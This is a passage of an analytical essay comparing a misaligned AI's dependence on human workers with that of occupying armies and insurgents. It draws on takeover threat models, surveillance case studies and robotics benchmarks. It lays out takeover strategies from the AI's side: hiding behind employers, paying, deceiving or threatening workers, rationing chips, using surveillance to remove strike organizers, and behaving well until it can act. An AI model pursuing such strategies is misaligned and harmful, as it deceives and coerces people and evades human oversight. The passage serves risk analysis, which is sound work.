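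That seems right for the fabs, but less so further up the supply chain. Collier pointed out that companies have less incentive to automate the production of many upstream components. A small supplier that makes one valve for ASML may never train an AI to do it. Cotra expects general-purpose robots to fill such gaps, but whether they can depends on how good they become.

Her second reply is that an AI might not need the old staff's knowledge if it could learn quickly enough for itself. It could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. Low yields would be expensive but tolerable at first. A fab where 45 percent of the chips worked instead of 90 would need twice as many wafers for the same output. It would be worse if almost none of the chips worked and nobody could tell which of the 1,000 steps was at fault.

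AI Impacts argues that an AI could not count on such skills until it had tested them, and that people could notice an AI practicing chipmaking much more easily than they could notice it lying about its goals. But if Cotra's first reply is correct, the practice would not look suspicious, because companies would be paying for it and people would see a fab becoming more efficient.

If an AI lost the staff before it had learned their jobs, it would have to restart production before too many of its existing chips failed. At a failure rate of 9 percent a year, about 62 percent would still work after five years. If Lee is right and the restart took twenty years, about 15 percent would be left, or fewer if the failure rate rose with age. One commenter on the AI Impacts post objected that the post overstated such problems because it did not try to solve them from the AI's side. For example, an AI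 might run on a tenth of its chips and keep the rest switched off as spares, which would also reduce the power and cooling it needed. That could give it many more years to learn chipmaking, but it would still need people or robots to swap the chips and keep the power on.

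## Would needing human workers weaken an AI as it weakens an occupier?

An AI that killed everyone today would very probably destroy itself too. AI Impacts makes this argument in reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. He wrote in 2022 that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone dropping dead at once. AI Impacts points out that both sides can lose a conflict. With nobody at work, the grid would fail, broken parts would stay broken and no new chips would arrive.

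Cotra writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that taking away all the people would still reduce output to zero in every major sector of the economy. Tractors and harvesters have greatly increased what a farmer can grow, but without farmers they would stand idle. She thinks AI research may soon become the first exception, because large teams of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) might make some slow progress without people. She expects mining, power and chipmaking to take longer.

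One objection is that an AI could learn to do all this work itself. AI Impacts replies, as it does about chipmaking, that the AI could not rely on untested skills and that people would notice the tests. Robots with hands as good as ours would help a great deal but would not be enough, because some of the work, such as repairing a chip-making machine, takes skills that very few people have.

The AI might instead enslave or persuade the people with the skills, and keep them working until it had learned to replace them. AI Impacts accepts that this could work if the AI got all of them to cooperate. But these people live in many countries with different politics, so getting them all to cooperate would be much harder than winning over a small group it chose.

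The AI might also not care whether it survived. AI Impacts answers that the usual reason for expecting an AI to kill everyone is that it has long-term goals, which it could not pursue if it stopped running. An AI without long-term goals would have less reason to seek power. That seems right but incomplete. AI Impacts concedes that some people kill others and themselves. An AI could also overestimate its own abilities and attack too early.

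The reader who complained that AI Impacts had not looked at the problem from the AI's side agreed that an AI would need people for some time, but disagreed about how long, saying the post had overlooked "obvious partial mitigations". For example, an AI could make its chips last longer and redirect fuel from whole cities to a few data centers. With these measures, killing everyone would still be risky for the AI, but it might no longer be certain to fail. An AI that expected its developers to shut it down next week might try it even if the odds were poor.

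### Extinction and takeover

While an AI depends on human work, that dependence is therefore a strong argument against sudden human extinction. It is a much weaker argument against takeover, because a ruler can govern people it needs. Germany extracted an enormous amount of work from France without being able to replace the French. Cotra accepts that an AI might hold power while people still did key physical jobs for it, and she warns in Planned Obsolescence against waiting for a self-sufficient AI before putting safety measures in place.

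*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech*, an online essay, makes the same distinction. It argues that an AI could rule the world without robots by enslaving people, but could not do without people until it had machines that could run without them. Until then it would remain vulnerable, because it needs a constant supply of electricity and people do not. Humanity can survive without electricity, but a long blackout in a modern city stops the water pumps and empties the pharmacies. People could outlast an AI in a contest over the grid, but a great many of them might die.

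An AI's need for some people would not protect everyone. If it needed tens of millions of workers, it would also need the farmers who fed them and probably the doctors who treated them. That need would give it no reason to look after the billions of others, except to keep the workers from rebelling on their behalf.

### An occupier and an AI compared

The table compares an occupying army with an AI that had power over people but still needed their work.

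| | Occupying army | AI that still needs workers |
|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Obvious from its uniforms and checkpoints | Could pass for an ordinary employer or a useful product |
| What it needs from people | Above all information; also food, transport and labor | Above all labor; information if it has organized enemies |
| Substitutes | Soldiers and engineers from home | Other local workers, then robots |
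| Ability to pay | Money from home or from the conquered | Money it earns, controls or steals |
| Ability to wait | Limited by cost, rival powers and voters at home | Limited by wear on its machines, rival AI systems and the risk of discovery |
| Harm to those who refuse | Arrest, expulsion, hunger | Lost wages; perhaps also lost services or violence |

An AI would have more trouble than most occupiers replacing workers who refuse to cooperate. When German railwaymen refused to run trains in the Ruhr, France sent its own. An AI has no home country to supply loyal workers, so until it has good robots, all its workers have to come from the population it rules.

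An AI's supply chain is also spread across more countries than most empires could control. Chips depend on factories in Taiwan, machines from the Netherlands and materials from China, among other things. An AI that controlled one government could not order the others to keep exporting. This is the best part of AI Impacts's reply about persuasion. But after an export ban, the chips already in use would take years to wear out. Cutting off the electricity could stop an AI within days, but the power stations might all be inside the territory it controlled.

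In the other rows of the table, the AI often has an advantage over the occupier. Voters who tire of a foreign war can bring their army home, but they could not recall an AI that had taken over. The AI could also avoid looking like a ruler, which an army occupying the Ruhr could not do.

### Workers who do not know whom they serve

People cannot refuse to serve a misaligned AI if they do not know they are serving one. A turbine technician at a data center already keeps AI running for a wage. If that AI began pursuing its own goals, the technician's next shift would look the same as the last. The orders would still come from a human supervisor, who would get them from a manager, who might believe the company's AI system was giving good maintenance advice.

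An AI that needed human workers could get their labor through their employers. AI Impacts's argument may suggest that it would have to persuade each worker separately, but Germany got French railwaymen to work by giving orders to the French state, which employed and policed them. An AI that influenced the managers of a power company could likewise get the work of everyone on the payroll. A technician who refused would lose a month's pay, and could not be sure that an AI was behind the orders.

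After an open takeover, an AI would find it harder to hide from workers that they were working for it. Rumors would spread, and some orders would make sense only if the AI had goals of its own. Yet even people who knew might keep working. They would need to eat, they would not know how many others were willing to stop, and some of the electricity that power plant workers produced would still go to hospitals.

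### Pay, persuasion, deception and threats

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, wrote on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI systems without bodies could get help from people by paying, deceiving or threatening them, or by sincerely promising to treat them well after taking power. People who agreed could own property on an AI's behalf, and to the authorities this would look like an ordinary human business.

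Money might be the easiest of these to get. Karnofsky estimated that whoever built the first AI able to do a remote worker's job could use the computing power that trained it to run several hundred million copies for a year. That is 5 to 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The estimate relies on older forecasts of computing costs and could be far off, but even a much smaller workforce of skilled programmers and traders could earn enough to pay many electricians. A government that understood what was happening could freeze the AI's accounts, so the money would be most useful while the AI was hidden or after it controlled the banks.

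Paying people does not make them loyal. The commanders paid to guard American trucks in Afghanistan may have passed some of the money to the Taliban, and a mechanic could work for an AI and still report it. But much useful work does not require loyalty. If the mechanic replaces a cooling pump, the pump works regardless of what the mechanic thinks of the AI.

Deception costs less than pay but can fail all at once. Thousands of workers could learn from one leaked document that their employer was a front, and learning it on the same day would help them act together. Threats expose the AI immediately. They also require somebody or something to carry them out, and skilled workers are hard to replace once they have fled or gone to prison.

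Some people would help an AI willingly. A few might think it deserved to rule, and more might want to be on good terms with the winner. Kalyvas's evidence suggests that the second group could be large, because civilians in wars tend to cooperate with whoever controls their area. An AI that looked certain to win could recruit people who disliked it, although they might leave just as readily if it began to lose.

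### AI agents that already hire people

RentAHuman, an online marketplace where AI agents could hire people for tasks the agents could not do themselves, opened in February 2026. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, downloaded all 303 listings that were public on February 20. Ninety-nine came through channels built for software, and the rest through the ordinary website. The listings attracted 50,953 applications, although the median pay was $25 per worker and more than a third offered less than $10.

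The 99 listings posted through a software channel may include some from people, and AI agents may have posted others through the website. Public labels described the poster as human on 300 of the 303 listings, including all 99, so workers who wanted to refuse work from a machine would not have known which listings to avoid. The company had better information because its servers recorded which channel each listing came through.

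By May the site carried more physical work. Reviewers for *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) read 779 task listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and found that 48.5 percent required physical action. Labels now identified 72 as coming from an agent or bot, and 75 percent of those required physical action, compared with 44.7 percent of listings labeled human. But the 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and 30 of them were for research fieldwork, so a few busy posters could account for much of the difference. The labels also do not show that an AI acted without a person directing it.

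In 37 percent of the listings, the employer asked for photographs, and in 31 percent, for proof of the worker's identity. An employer that cannot visit a site needs another way to check what happened there. A photograph is good evidence that somebody put up a sign, but not that somebody repaired a gearbox properly. An AI that hired mechanics this way would have the same trouble detecting deliberately bad work as an occupier does.

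Both studies describe what people advertised, which may be very different from what anyone did. Posters had canceled more than half of the 779 listings. Either Mehta or Deshkumar tried one small online task and sent in the proof, but was never accepted or paid. RentAHuman advertised more than 787,000 worker profiles in December 2026, but people who create profiles may not turn up for work. Two competing sites that YeckehZaare checked in August had a total of four listings. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), which reviews what AI agents can and cannot do, advises against generalizing from RentAHuman until researchers have repeated the measurements on other platforms and at other times.

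Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup, provides a little evidence about longer employment. In April 2026 it opened a shop managed by Luna, an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. KQED's *When Your Boss Is AI (And Can Fire You)* (2026) reports that in August Luna decided to dismiss an employee it had hired, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had by then forgotten its own rule about lateness, according to Stan's *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (2026). People reviewed the decision and carried it out, and Pandey's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (2026) notes that Luna had difficulty acting unless somebody prompted it.

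Andon Labs had also given an AI agent a lease, a budget and full authority to run a café in Stockholm, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Such projects warrant skepticism. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the San Francisco shop except to promote the startup.

Still, the shop's employees knew their manager was an AI and came to work anyway. The applicants on RentAHuman had at least chosen a site that advertised AI employers. Evidently, some people will take instructions from an AI for ordinary wages. But none of these workers had reason to think the AI was hostile, and selling goods or collecting packages is very different from maintaining a power station.

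### Cameras and earpieces

An AI's most serious shortage might be of experts, because an electrician or a chip engineer takes years to train. The AI could get around this by supplying the expertise itself and guiding unskilled workers through cameras and earpieces, an arrangement that Ajeya Cotra and Timothy Lee discussed. Lee thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything people do at a reasonable cost, but he doubts that people would put up with it.

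Cotra and Lee disagreed about how many people an AI would need. Cotra suggested thousands, working alongside millions of robots and doing the odd jobs left over, as people do in highly automated factories today. Lee thought it would be more like tens of millions. If a thousand people were enough, he argued, the AI would hardly need them, because it could use robots that broke down every week and keep repairing them. He thought people would remain useful because the leftover jobs are so varied and scattered, like those at the Chilean mine.

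In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) expect AI-directed human labor, meaning physical work done under an AI's moment-to-moment instructions, to come before factories that run without people. Workers would carry phones or other sensors so an AI could follow their actions and advise them as they worked. The AI could also reorganize whole factories and coordinate many crews on a complicated project.

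One estimate is that human workers directed by AI could produce about 10 times today's physical output. Better instructions might make the average worker about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average. Better management might triple a firm's output, since the top firms are around three times as productive as the average. Perhaps twice as many people would do physical work once AI had taken over office jobs. Multiplying these factors gives 2 × 3 × 2 = 12, which is rounded to about 10.

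They describe this as a rough note, and the number could easily be too high. Some workers are better because they are stronger or have steadier hands, which an earpiece cannot change. Twelve times as much output would also require more materials and machines. But to withstand a strike by experts, an AI would only need untrained people to do the experts' jobs well enough to keep the power on, which would take far less than a tenfold gain.

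An AI that could coach unskilled workers might replace staff more easily than an occupier can. France needed months to get the Ruhr's railways running properly with outside staff, partly because they had to learn an unfamiliar system. If an AI already knew the system, it might make replacements useful within days. It could then choose the most willing or most frightened people from a much larger pool. Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a similar stage before robots take over, in which superintelligent AI coaches unskilled workers through construction jobs over their phones.

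The closest thing to a real test suggests that an AI would have trouble directing human workers remotely. When American advisers tried to guide Afghan mechanics over video calls in 2021, the number of Black Hawks ready to fly still fell sharply. That decline had other causes too, and an AI could give each mechanic much more attention than a few advisers could. But an AI giving instructions over video still couldn't supply a missing spare part or feel whether a bolt is too tight.

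The camera would also make it harder to do bad work on purpose. A worker who wanted to slow an occupier down could misplace a file or leave a part loose and blame bad luck. That would be riskier if a camera recorded every movement and an AI could check the work against how the job should be done.

### If people hand over control willingly

The comparison with an occupier assumes that the AI has to seize power. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as its author's own view, predicts that people will hand over power by connecting the best available AI to power grids, banks and other important systems, because it makes those systems cheaper and more reliable. If one of those AI systems later turned out to be dangerous, it would already be running much of what it needed.

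The essay's main mechanism is competition. Suppose two investment firms use equally good AI systems that trade better than people. One firm studies each recommendation before acting on it, while the other does what its AI suggests. The second can make hundreds or thousands more trades a day, so it earns far more. Firms that insist on understanding their AI therefore lose business to firms that don't.

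People would then lose more and more by turning the AI off. In another of the essay's examples, a hospital adopts AI and goes from saving 100 lives a week to saving 200. Removing the AI would return the hospital to what everyone recently considered normal, but 100 more patients would die each week. The essay also describes how, when Thomas Edison died in 1931, the U.S. government considered turning off the nation's electricity for two minutes in tribute. Critics objected that this would be expensive and dangerous, and the plan was replaced with a voluntary one-minute dimming of the lights.

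People would also depend on the AI that needed their labor. Electricians already have a reason not to walk out, because hospitals need power, and that reason would grow stronger once hospitals also needed the AI. Strikers in the occupied Ruhr faced a milder form of this problem, since their refusal to work cost Germany several times what the occupiers gained.

The essay probably makes the handover sound too inevitable. American voters have been turning down local data centers, and even at Andon Labs's shop, people made the final decision about a dismissal. Competition also explains less where a regulator sets the rules for everyone, as in much of the power industry. But the handover need not be complete, since an AI that ran the maintenance schedules of a few large utilities would already have thousands of people following its instructions.

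### Before open conflict, the AI resembles the insurgent

While a misaligned AI is still hiding, it is closer to a guerrilla in a village than to an occupier. The counterinsurgency writers did not have this case in mind, so the rest of this comparison is an inference from their theory, with no direct evidence for it.

Karnofsky also compares AI systems to people planning a revolution, who avoid small, doomed attacks on the government. He imagines the systems mostly behaving well while they wait for a chance to act together. He expects a few incidents, but not enough to make the world give up AI. If the systems' aims became obvious too early, people could shut down the relatively few places that hold most of the servers. The systems would therefore want somewhere safe to operate from, as guerrillas want a base that the army cannot reach.

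Kalyvas's theory suggests that denunciation should be a serious danger to AIs that need human workers, because people inform more readily when retaliation is unlikely. An engineer who reports an AI for suspicious behavior today has little to fear from the AI itself, much like a villager who informs on insurgents in a town the government fully controls. The engineer may have more to fear from an employer that does not want to delay a product.

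The engineer may not know that the AI is misaligned. Kalyvas's villagers usually know who the rebels are and keep quiet out of fear. People around an AI that hides its misalignment, though, might be willing to talk but have nothing to report, because it could do its job as well as any other system. Those who did report something would often be wrong, and a company that investigated many false alarms might take the next report less seriously. Other AI systems could be better informants than people, unless they were cooperating with the misaligned one.

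Needing human workers makes it harder for an AI to hide. Each person who knowingly helps an AI can also betray it, as often happened in the French resistance. A deceived helper cannot give away the AI's purpose, but might stop work or call the police after discovering it. A hidden AI would be safest buying work that looked normal and that somebody else was already paying for. Anything unusual, such as a private power supply that no business needed, would attract attention. Cotra suggests that people could look for such signs, because an AI attempting a takeover soon would have to take steps toward supporting itself.

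An AI also has a less secure hiding place than a guerrilla, who can leave the village for the hills. It has to run on somebody's computers, and at first these belong to the people it is hiding from. A captured guerrilla can betray only the people he knows, but if developers caught one copy of an AI working against them, they would have reason to suspect every other copy of the same model and could shut them all down.

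## Can machine surveillance replace local informers?

If a government could identify its enemies with cameras and intercepted messages, it would rely much less on their neighbors to inform on them. Meserole (2018), in *Wars of None*, called this the "big brother" approach. Counterinsurgents have usually tried to coax or force information out of civilians, but he argued that a government with enough sensors and computing power "may bypass civilians altogether". He also described the opposite future, in which insurgents get cheap AI weapons. He expected some of both, with the technology helping insurgents in weak states and leaving them less room to operate everywhere else.

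A good informer supplies several kinds of information, and machines can replace some of them more easily than others.

| What an informer knows | Machine source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: who belongs to the rebels | Contacts between phones, face recognition, captured files | Flags people who merely know or resemble members |
| Location: where they are tonight | Phone signals, cameras, drones | Misses people who leave their phones at home |
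| Intention: what they plan to do | Intercepted calls and messages | People who expect to be overheard say less |
| Context: what a meeting or building is for | Maps and official records | Records go out of date |

### Phone coverage in Iraq

At the start of 2004, less than 10 percent of Iraqis lived within range of a cell phone signal. As the network spread, insurgents could use phones to coordinate attacks and set off bombs. The army could track those phones and intercept their calls, and residents could report insurgents by phone without going near a soldier.

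In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?*, Shapiro and Weidmann (2015) tested which effect was larger. They combined the opening dates of 2,416 phone towers between 2004 and 2009 with the same attack records that Berman and colleagues used. Across 63 districts, they compared the change in towers in one month with the change in attacks in the next. In their strictest test, an increase of 1.8 towers (one standard deviation) led to about 1.1 fewer attacks, or 10 percent of the average. This estimate is only marginally significant, and the effect faded after about two months.

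A second comparison is more convincing. Some towers brought a signal to new areas, while others added capacity where people already had one. Attacks fell only around the towers that brought new coverage, by about 40 percent of the average there. If phone companies had chosen places where violence was falling anyway, attacks should have fallen around both kinds of tower.

Shapiro and Weidmann cautiously credit tips more than interception. They reasoned that intercepted calls mostly help an army catch senior insurgents who operate across a whole district, so interception should have little effect specific to the few kilometers around a new tower. Tips should reduce attacks there because residents can now report what they see. The decline in attacks was also largest in Sunni areas, where talking to the Americans in person was probably most dangerous. Roadside bombings fell around new towers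 but mortar attacks did not, perhaps because insurgents can fire a mortar without entering the neighborhood.

This reasoning is plausible but not conclusive. A new tower could also help an army locate a bomb maker who lived beside it, and the effect of interception would then be mistaken for the effect of tips. Data on both are secret, so nobody outside the military can check directly. The comparison between bombs and mortars also depends on soldiers having recorded each attack correctly. In a Militaire Spectator review of a later book by Berman, Felter and Shapiro, Claver and Willmetts quote a complaint that 10 to 20 percent of reports had the wrong category.

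If Shapiro and Weidmann are right, phones helped the army mainly by making informers safer. In Kalyvas's example, a villager informs only if the chance of retaliation is below 33 percent. If calling anonymously lowered that chance from 40 to 20 percent, the villager would decide to inform, even with the same opinion of the government as before.

The result may not hold for weaker governments. Shapiro and Weidmann describe a study of Africa in which new phone coverage raised the chance of a recorded conflict event in the following year by 0.5 to 1 percentage point. Many African governments lacked the means to act on tips, although phones may also have made violence more likely to be reported. Insurgents have disagreed about whether phone networks help or hurt them. In *Coordination and security*, Shapiro and Siegel note that insurgents in Afghanistan and India attacked phone networks, while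 those in Iraq threatened companies that did too little to maintain them.

### Cameras and arrests in China

China has had decades to build surveillance in peacetime, with firm control of its territory, so its situation is closer to that of an AI that had already taken power. Xu (2020) argues in *To Repress or to Co-opt?* that people under a dictatorship hide their opposition, and a government that cannot tell who might organize a protest has to spend money on welfare for everyone to keep moderate critics from joining the radicals. Once the government can identify the radicals, arresting them is cheaper.

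Xu tested this with the Golden Shield Project, a national police surveillance system. Its first phase connected population databases to identity-card scanners in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If someone blacklisted for petitioning the authorities booked a train to Beijing, the system notified the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. About 40 prefectures had finished this phase by 2005, and about 280 finished later. Depending on the statistical method, counties in the early prefectures then spent 3.6 to 11.6 percent more on public security than the others.

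The second phase added street cameras, which 660 pilot counties and districts received in three waves between 2008 and 2012. The cameras led to about 0.1 more political prisoners per pilot county each year, nearly doubling the average of 0.13. Meanwhile, welfare spending grew more slowly in counties that had completed the first phase.

The slower growth in welfare is a reason to doubt that an indifferent ruler would look after people. Such a ruler provides services to get information in Berman and colleagues' model and to keep people quiet in Xu's, and surveillance weakens both motives.

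The arrests are better evidence than the additional security spending, some of which may have paid for the surveillance system itself. Xu also found that past arrests did not predict which counties became pilots. But arrests do not show that the police found the right people. The gap in arrests between pilot and other counties had also closed by 2017. Xu suggests that the police may have run out of dissidents to arrest or that dissidents may have learned to hide, but the data cannot show which.

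China still employs many people to watch others. In an interview with Cheung (2024, *Surveillance State*) about his book on the subject, the political scientist Minxin Pei argues that the regime's control owes less to facial recognition and GPS tracking than to people. Xu's example partly supports him, because a computer flagged the petitioner's ticket but police officers had to stop the journey. However, the officers were employees following orders, and nobody had to volunteer a tip.

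Replacing informers with machines might even reduce resentment. In *The Social Costs of Digital vs. In-Person Surveillance*, Xu reports a survey experiment with more than 500 students at two Chinese universities. Digital and in-person surveillance both discouraged civic participation, but digital surveillance was less likely to damage the students' trust in each other or their view of the regime's legitimacy. The students may not have answered frankly, but it makes sense that people would mind a camera less than a roommate who reports on them.

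### More records and enough analysts to read them

In the 1940s, a villager in the Argolid left few traces outside his neighbors' memories, but people now leave them all day through phones, bank cards and official files. The Nation (2026) describes a system that U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement uses to compile dossiers on people it may deport. It draws on passport, Social Security and tax records, though none of those people meant to inform on themselves. A ruler that took over such databases would start with years of information about the population, whereas an occupying army has usually started with very little.

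Until recently, armies collected far more intelligence than they could examine. In one case that the Carnegie Endowment recounts, five people watched drone video all day and still missed a lot. The Pentagon started Project Maven to have AI search such footage, and Maven now combines many kinds of intelligence and recommends targets. Feldstein (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War*, reports that targeting took about 2,000 people in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and that by 2020 twenty soldiers using Maven could handle the same volume. According to a book he quotes, Maven raised the number of targets the United States could hit from under 100 a day to 1,000, and large language models raised it to 5,000.

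The United States used Maven, with Anthropic's Claude built in, in its 2026 war with Iran. It struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 by the ceasefire. These numbers are strong evidence that AI can remove the shortage of analysts, but weaker evidence that it can find insurgents, who can pass as civilians and are therefore harder to identify than airfields or missile sites. The numbers also do not show how many of the targets were the right ones.

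### Lavender and the meaning of a 10 percent error rate

Gaza is a closer test, because Israel was looking for fighters among civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes several digital tools that Israel's army used there. One tracked phones to monitor evacuations. Another, called the Gospel, listed buildings to attack, and one called Lavender rated people by their suspected links to armed groups.

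Lavender reportedly marked as many as 37,000 people and was wrong about 10 percent of the time. In *Israel’s lethal AI*, Nover attributes these figures to reports in *The Guardian* and +972 Magazine, which relied on anonymous Israeli intelligence officials. One source told +972 that he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the person was male (excerpted in Longreads, *Lavender*, 2024).

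The Israeli army disputes this account. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), it called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed fighters whom soldiers could attack. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the systems. The army may not know the true error rate either, as critics' concerns include a lack of assessments after strikes (Sylvia 2025).

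Even if the 10 percent figure is right, it would not apply to another war, because the share of false names depends on how common fighters are. Suppose a system flags 90 percent of fighters and wrongly flags 0.2 percent of everyone else. Among 2 million people, of whom 40,000 are fighters, it would flag 36,000 fighters and about 3,900 civilians, so roughly 10 percent of the names would be wrong. If there were only 600 fighters, about as many as the IRA had in 1993, the same system would flag 540 of them and about 4,000 civilians, so 88 percent of the names would be wrong.

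Informers are therefore hardest to replace when enemies are few. An AI looking for a handful of saboteurs among millions of workers would have this problem, and a witness who saw one of them loosen a bolt would be more useful than thousands of weak matches. The AI could reduce errors by combining independent sources, which is much easier with plenty of analysts. If it had time, it could also watch the people it had flagged for longer before acting.

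### When a list of names does not make violence selective

An army can also identify people without being able to find them. +972 and two partners obtained figures from an Israeli intelligence database that named 47,653 suspected fighters. Sources said the names came from documents captured from the armed groups. By May 2025, after 19 months of war, the army believed it had killed about 8,900 of them, less than a fifth.

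About 53,000 people had died in Gaza by then. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians* gets the percentage in its title by comparing that toll with the database's count of dead fighters. The army confirmed that the database existed but rejected the figures, though an earlier army statement had not disputed them. The database leaves out fighters whom the army could not name, and the death toll may itself be too low. The 83 percent covers all killing in the war, so it is not an error rate for Lavender or any other AI system.

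Better identification may not make violence selective. +972 also reported that the army had allowed up to 20 civilian deaths in an attack on one junior fighter. For the people next door, such an attack is close to indiscriminate even if the army has identified the fighter correctly, because staying out of the conflict does not protect them. According to American estimates that the magazine cites, Hamas recruited 15,000 people during the war, more than the database recorded as killed, though nobody knows how many would have joined anyway.

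Mistakes can also cut off the tips that might have corrected them. *Lessons From the Long War* (Griffiths 2019) reports that in Iraq in 2007 and 2008, each civilian casualty caused by Coalition forces was followed by almost one fewer tip a week. A ruler that relied on machines would need those tips less, but would also have fewer ways to discover that its machines were wrong.

### How much human judgment does surveillance need?

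The political scientist Jon Lindsay, a former U.S. Navy intelligence officer, thinks that AI makes people more important in war. Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue in *Prediction and Judgment* that machine learning makes prediction easier, which raises the value of good data and clear judgment about how to use the predictions, both of which are often missing in war. In an essay republished by Georgia Tech (2026), Lindsay adds that armies can use AI for targeting only because "countless human personnel everywhere work to keep it running". He suspects that Israel's loose rules about when to fire contributed more to civilian deaths in Gaza than excessive trust in Lavender did.

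His point about data has held up well. On the first day of the Iran war, an American cruise missile hit a girls' school in the town of Minab and killed more than 170 people, most of them children. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to a preliminary military assessment, intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had long since become a school. Almost anyone in Minab could have told the military that it was a school. The assessment also found that the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. It remains unclear whether AI contributed to the mistake, and officials told *The New York Times* that human error was the likelier cause.

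Enemies can also corrupt the data on purpose. In the Vietnam War, the United States used a computerized sensor network called Igloo White to direct air strikes on supply routes, and Lindsay notes that Vietnamese decoys often fooled it. People who know that an AI is reading their messages can write false ones, or leave their phones at home and meet in person. A few saboteurs could manage this, but it would be much harder for ten thousand power workers planning a strike, because they would need a quick way to reach each other.

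AI progress since 2023 has weakened Lindsay's argument about interpretation. Feldstein reports that in the Iran war, Maven combined intelligence from different sources, ranked targets, recommended weapons and drafted legal justifications. Analysts and staff officers used to do much of that work. A more capable system might also have caught the error at Minab by comparing the old map with recent photographs. However, Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) describes current models as brittle and sometimes confidently wrong, and warns that a model can pass a benchmark but behave very differently when people have only seconds to review its output. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) finds that armies are adopting AI faster than they are testing it. These are strong objections to using the systems now, but weaker reasons to expect that AI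 will always need human analysts.

Lindsay's point about judgment does not apply well to a misaligned AI. He argues that people must decide what matters because AI systems have no preferences or values of their own. A misaligned AI would have its own goals and would not need a commander to tell it whom to look for.

An AI that relied on machine surveillance would need fewer informers but more technicians to keep the equipment running. Someone has to replace the cameras, repair the phone towers and power the data centers. Feldstein, interviewed by Lawfare, describes AI targeting as a stack of sensors, data pipelines, software and weapons that takes decades and billions of dollars to build.

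### Needing workers but not informers

Much of the evidence for the first premise, that rulers suffer when people withdraw their cooperation, comes from armies that could not find their enemies. An AI that controlled a rich country's phone network, cameras and official records would probably have much less trouble finding its enemies. Tips might still help it find small groups who avoided electronics, but it could get those by paying or threatening a few people, without the goodwill of whole villages. It could also replace many of its workers without the loss of information that Lyall and Wilson found in mechanized armies.

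Surveillance cannot do the work of local people. A camera can show that a turbine technician stayed home, and phone records may show who persuaded her to, but the turbine still needs repair. The premise that local cooperation is necessary therefore still holds for labor, where cases like the Ruhr and the grounded Afghan helicopters support it best, but it is much weaker for information.

The same surveillance would make it harder for workers to withhold their labor. The French in the Ruhr expelled railwaymen they needed. An AI that could read the workers' messages might instead identify a few organizers before a strike began, remove only them, and keep everyone else at work.

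## How quickly could robots take over the work?

Surveillance might keep a turbine technician at her post, but an AI would still depend on her until a machine could do her job. Replacing everyone who supports AI, perhaps tens of millions of people, would take robots that can do the work and factories that can build enough of them. Better software can reach every robot within days, but factories take months or years to build, so very capable robots could still be scarce.

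### What robots could do in late 2026

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model, an AI that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. The company and its partners tried it on Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid robot picked loose metal brackets out of bins and put them in the right containers with a 96 percent success rate, according to Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

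This was a proof of concept. The Chinese report *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (ifeng, 2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose how many trials it ran, how long they lasted or how fast the line was moving. If the 96 percent applies to each bracket, the robot would get fifty in a row right only about 13 percent of the time, so somebody would still have to check its work. Success rates in the laboratory varied much more. A second ifeng report, *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), gives 93 percent for closing a toolbox, 75 percent for taking down a hanging cup and 52 percent for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model had never managed the toolbox or dustpan task.

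Language models can now control robots. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis gave them a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. Each model practiced each of ten tasks five times and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then attempted every task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and layouts. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of its 100 attempts, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 43.

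GPT-6.2 Astra fitted a part onto a cart that arrived on a conveyor in every attempt, and every model could walk the robot to its goal without disturbing the packages around it. But in 90 attempts across all the models, only five dishes got into the dishwasher rack, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine. Power stations have plenty of hoses, cables and seals, which, like laundry, bend when a robot picks them up.

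Both tests leave open most of what an AI would need to know before it dismissed its mechanics.

| | Car-parts trial | Simulated humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Hands | Handled rigid metal brackets | Failed with cloth and nearly all dishes |
| Repair | The job was sorting parts, not fixing machines | None of the ten tasks was a repair |
| Reliability | Length of the trial undisclosed | Ten tries per task, on a robot that cannot wear out |
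| Unfamiliar sites | Two car plants and one job | New rooms, but tasks the model had practiced |

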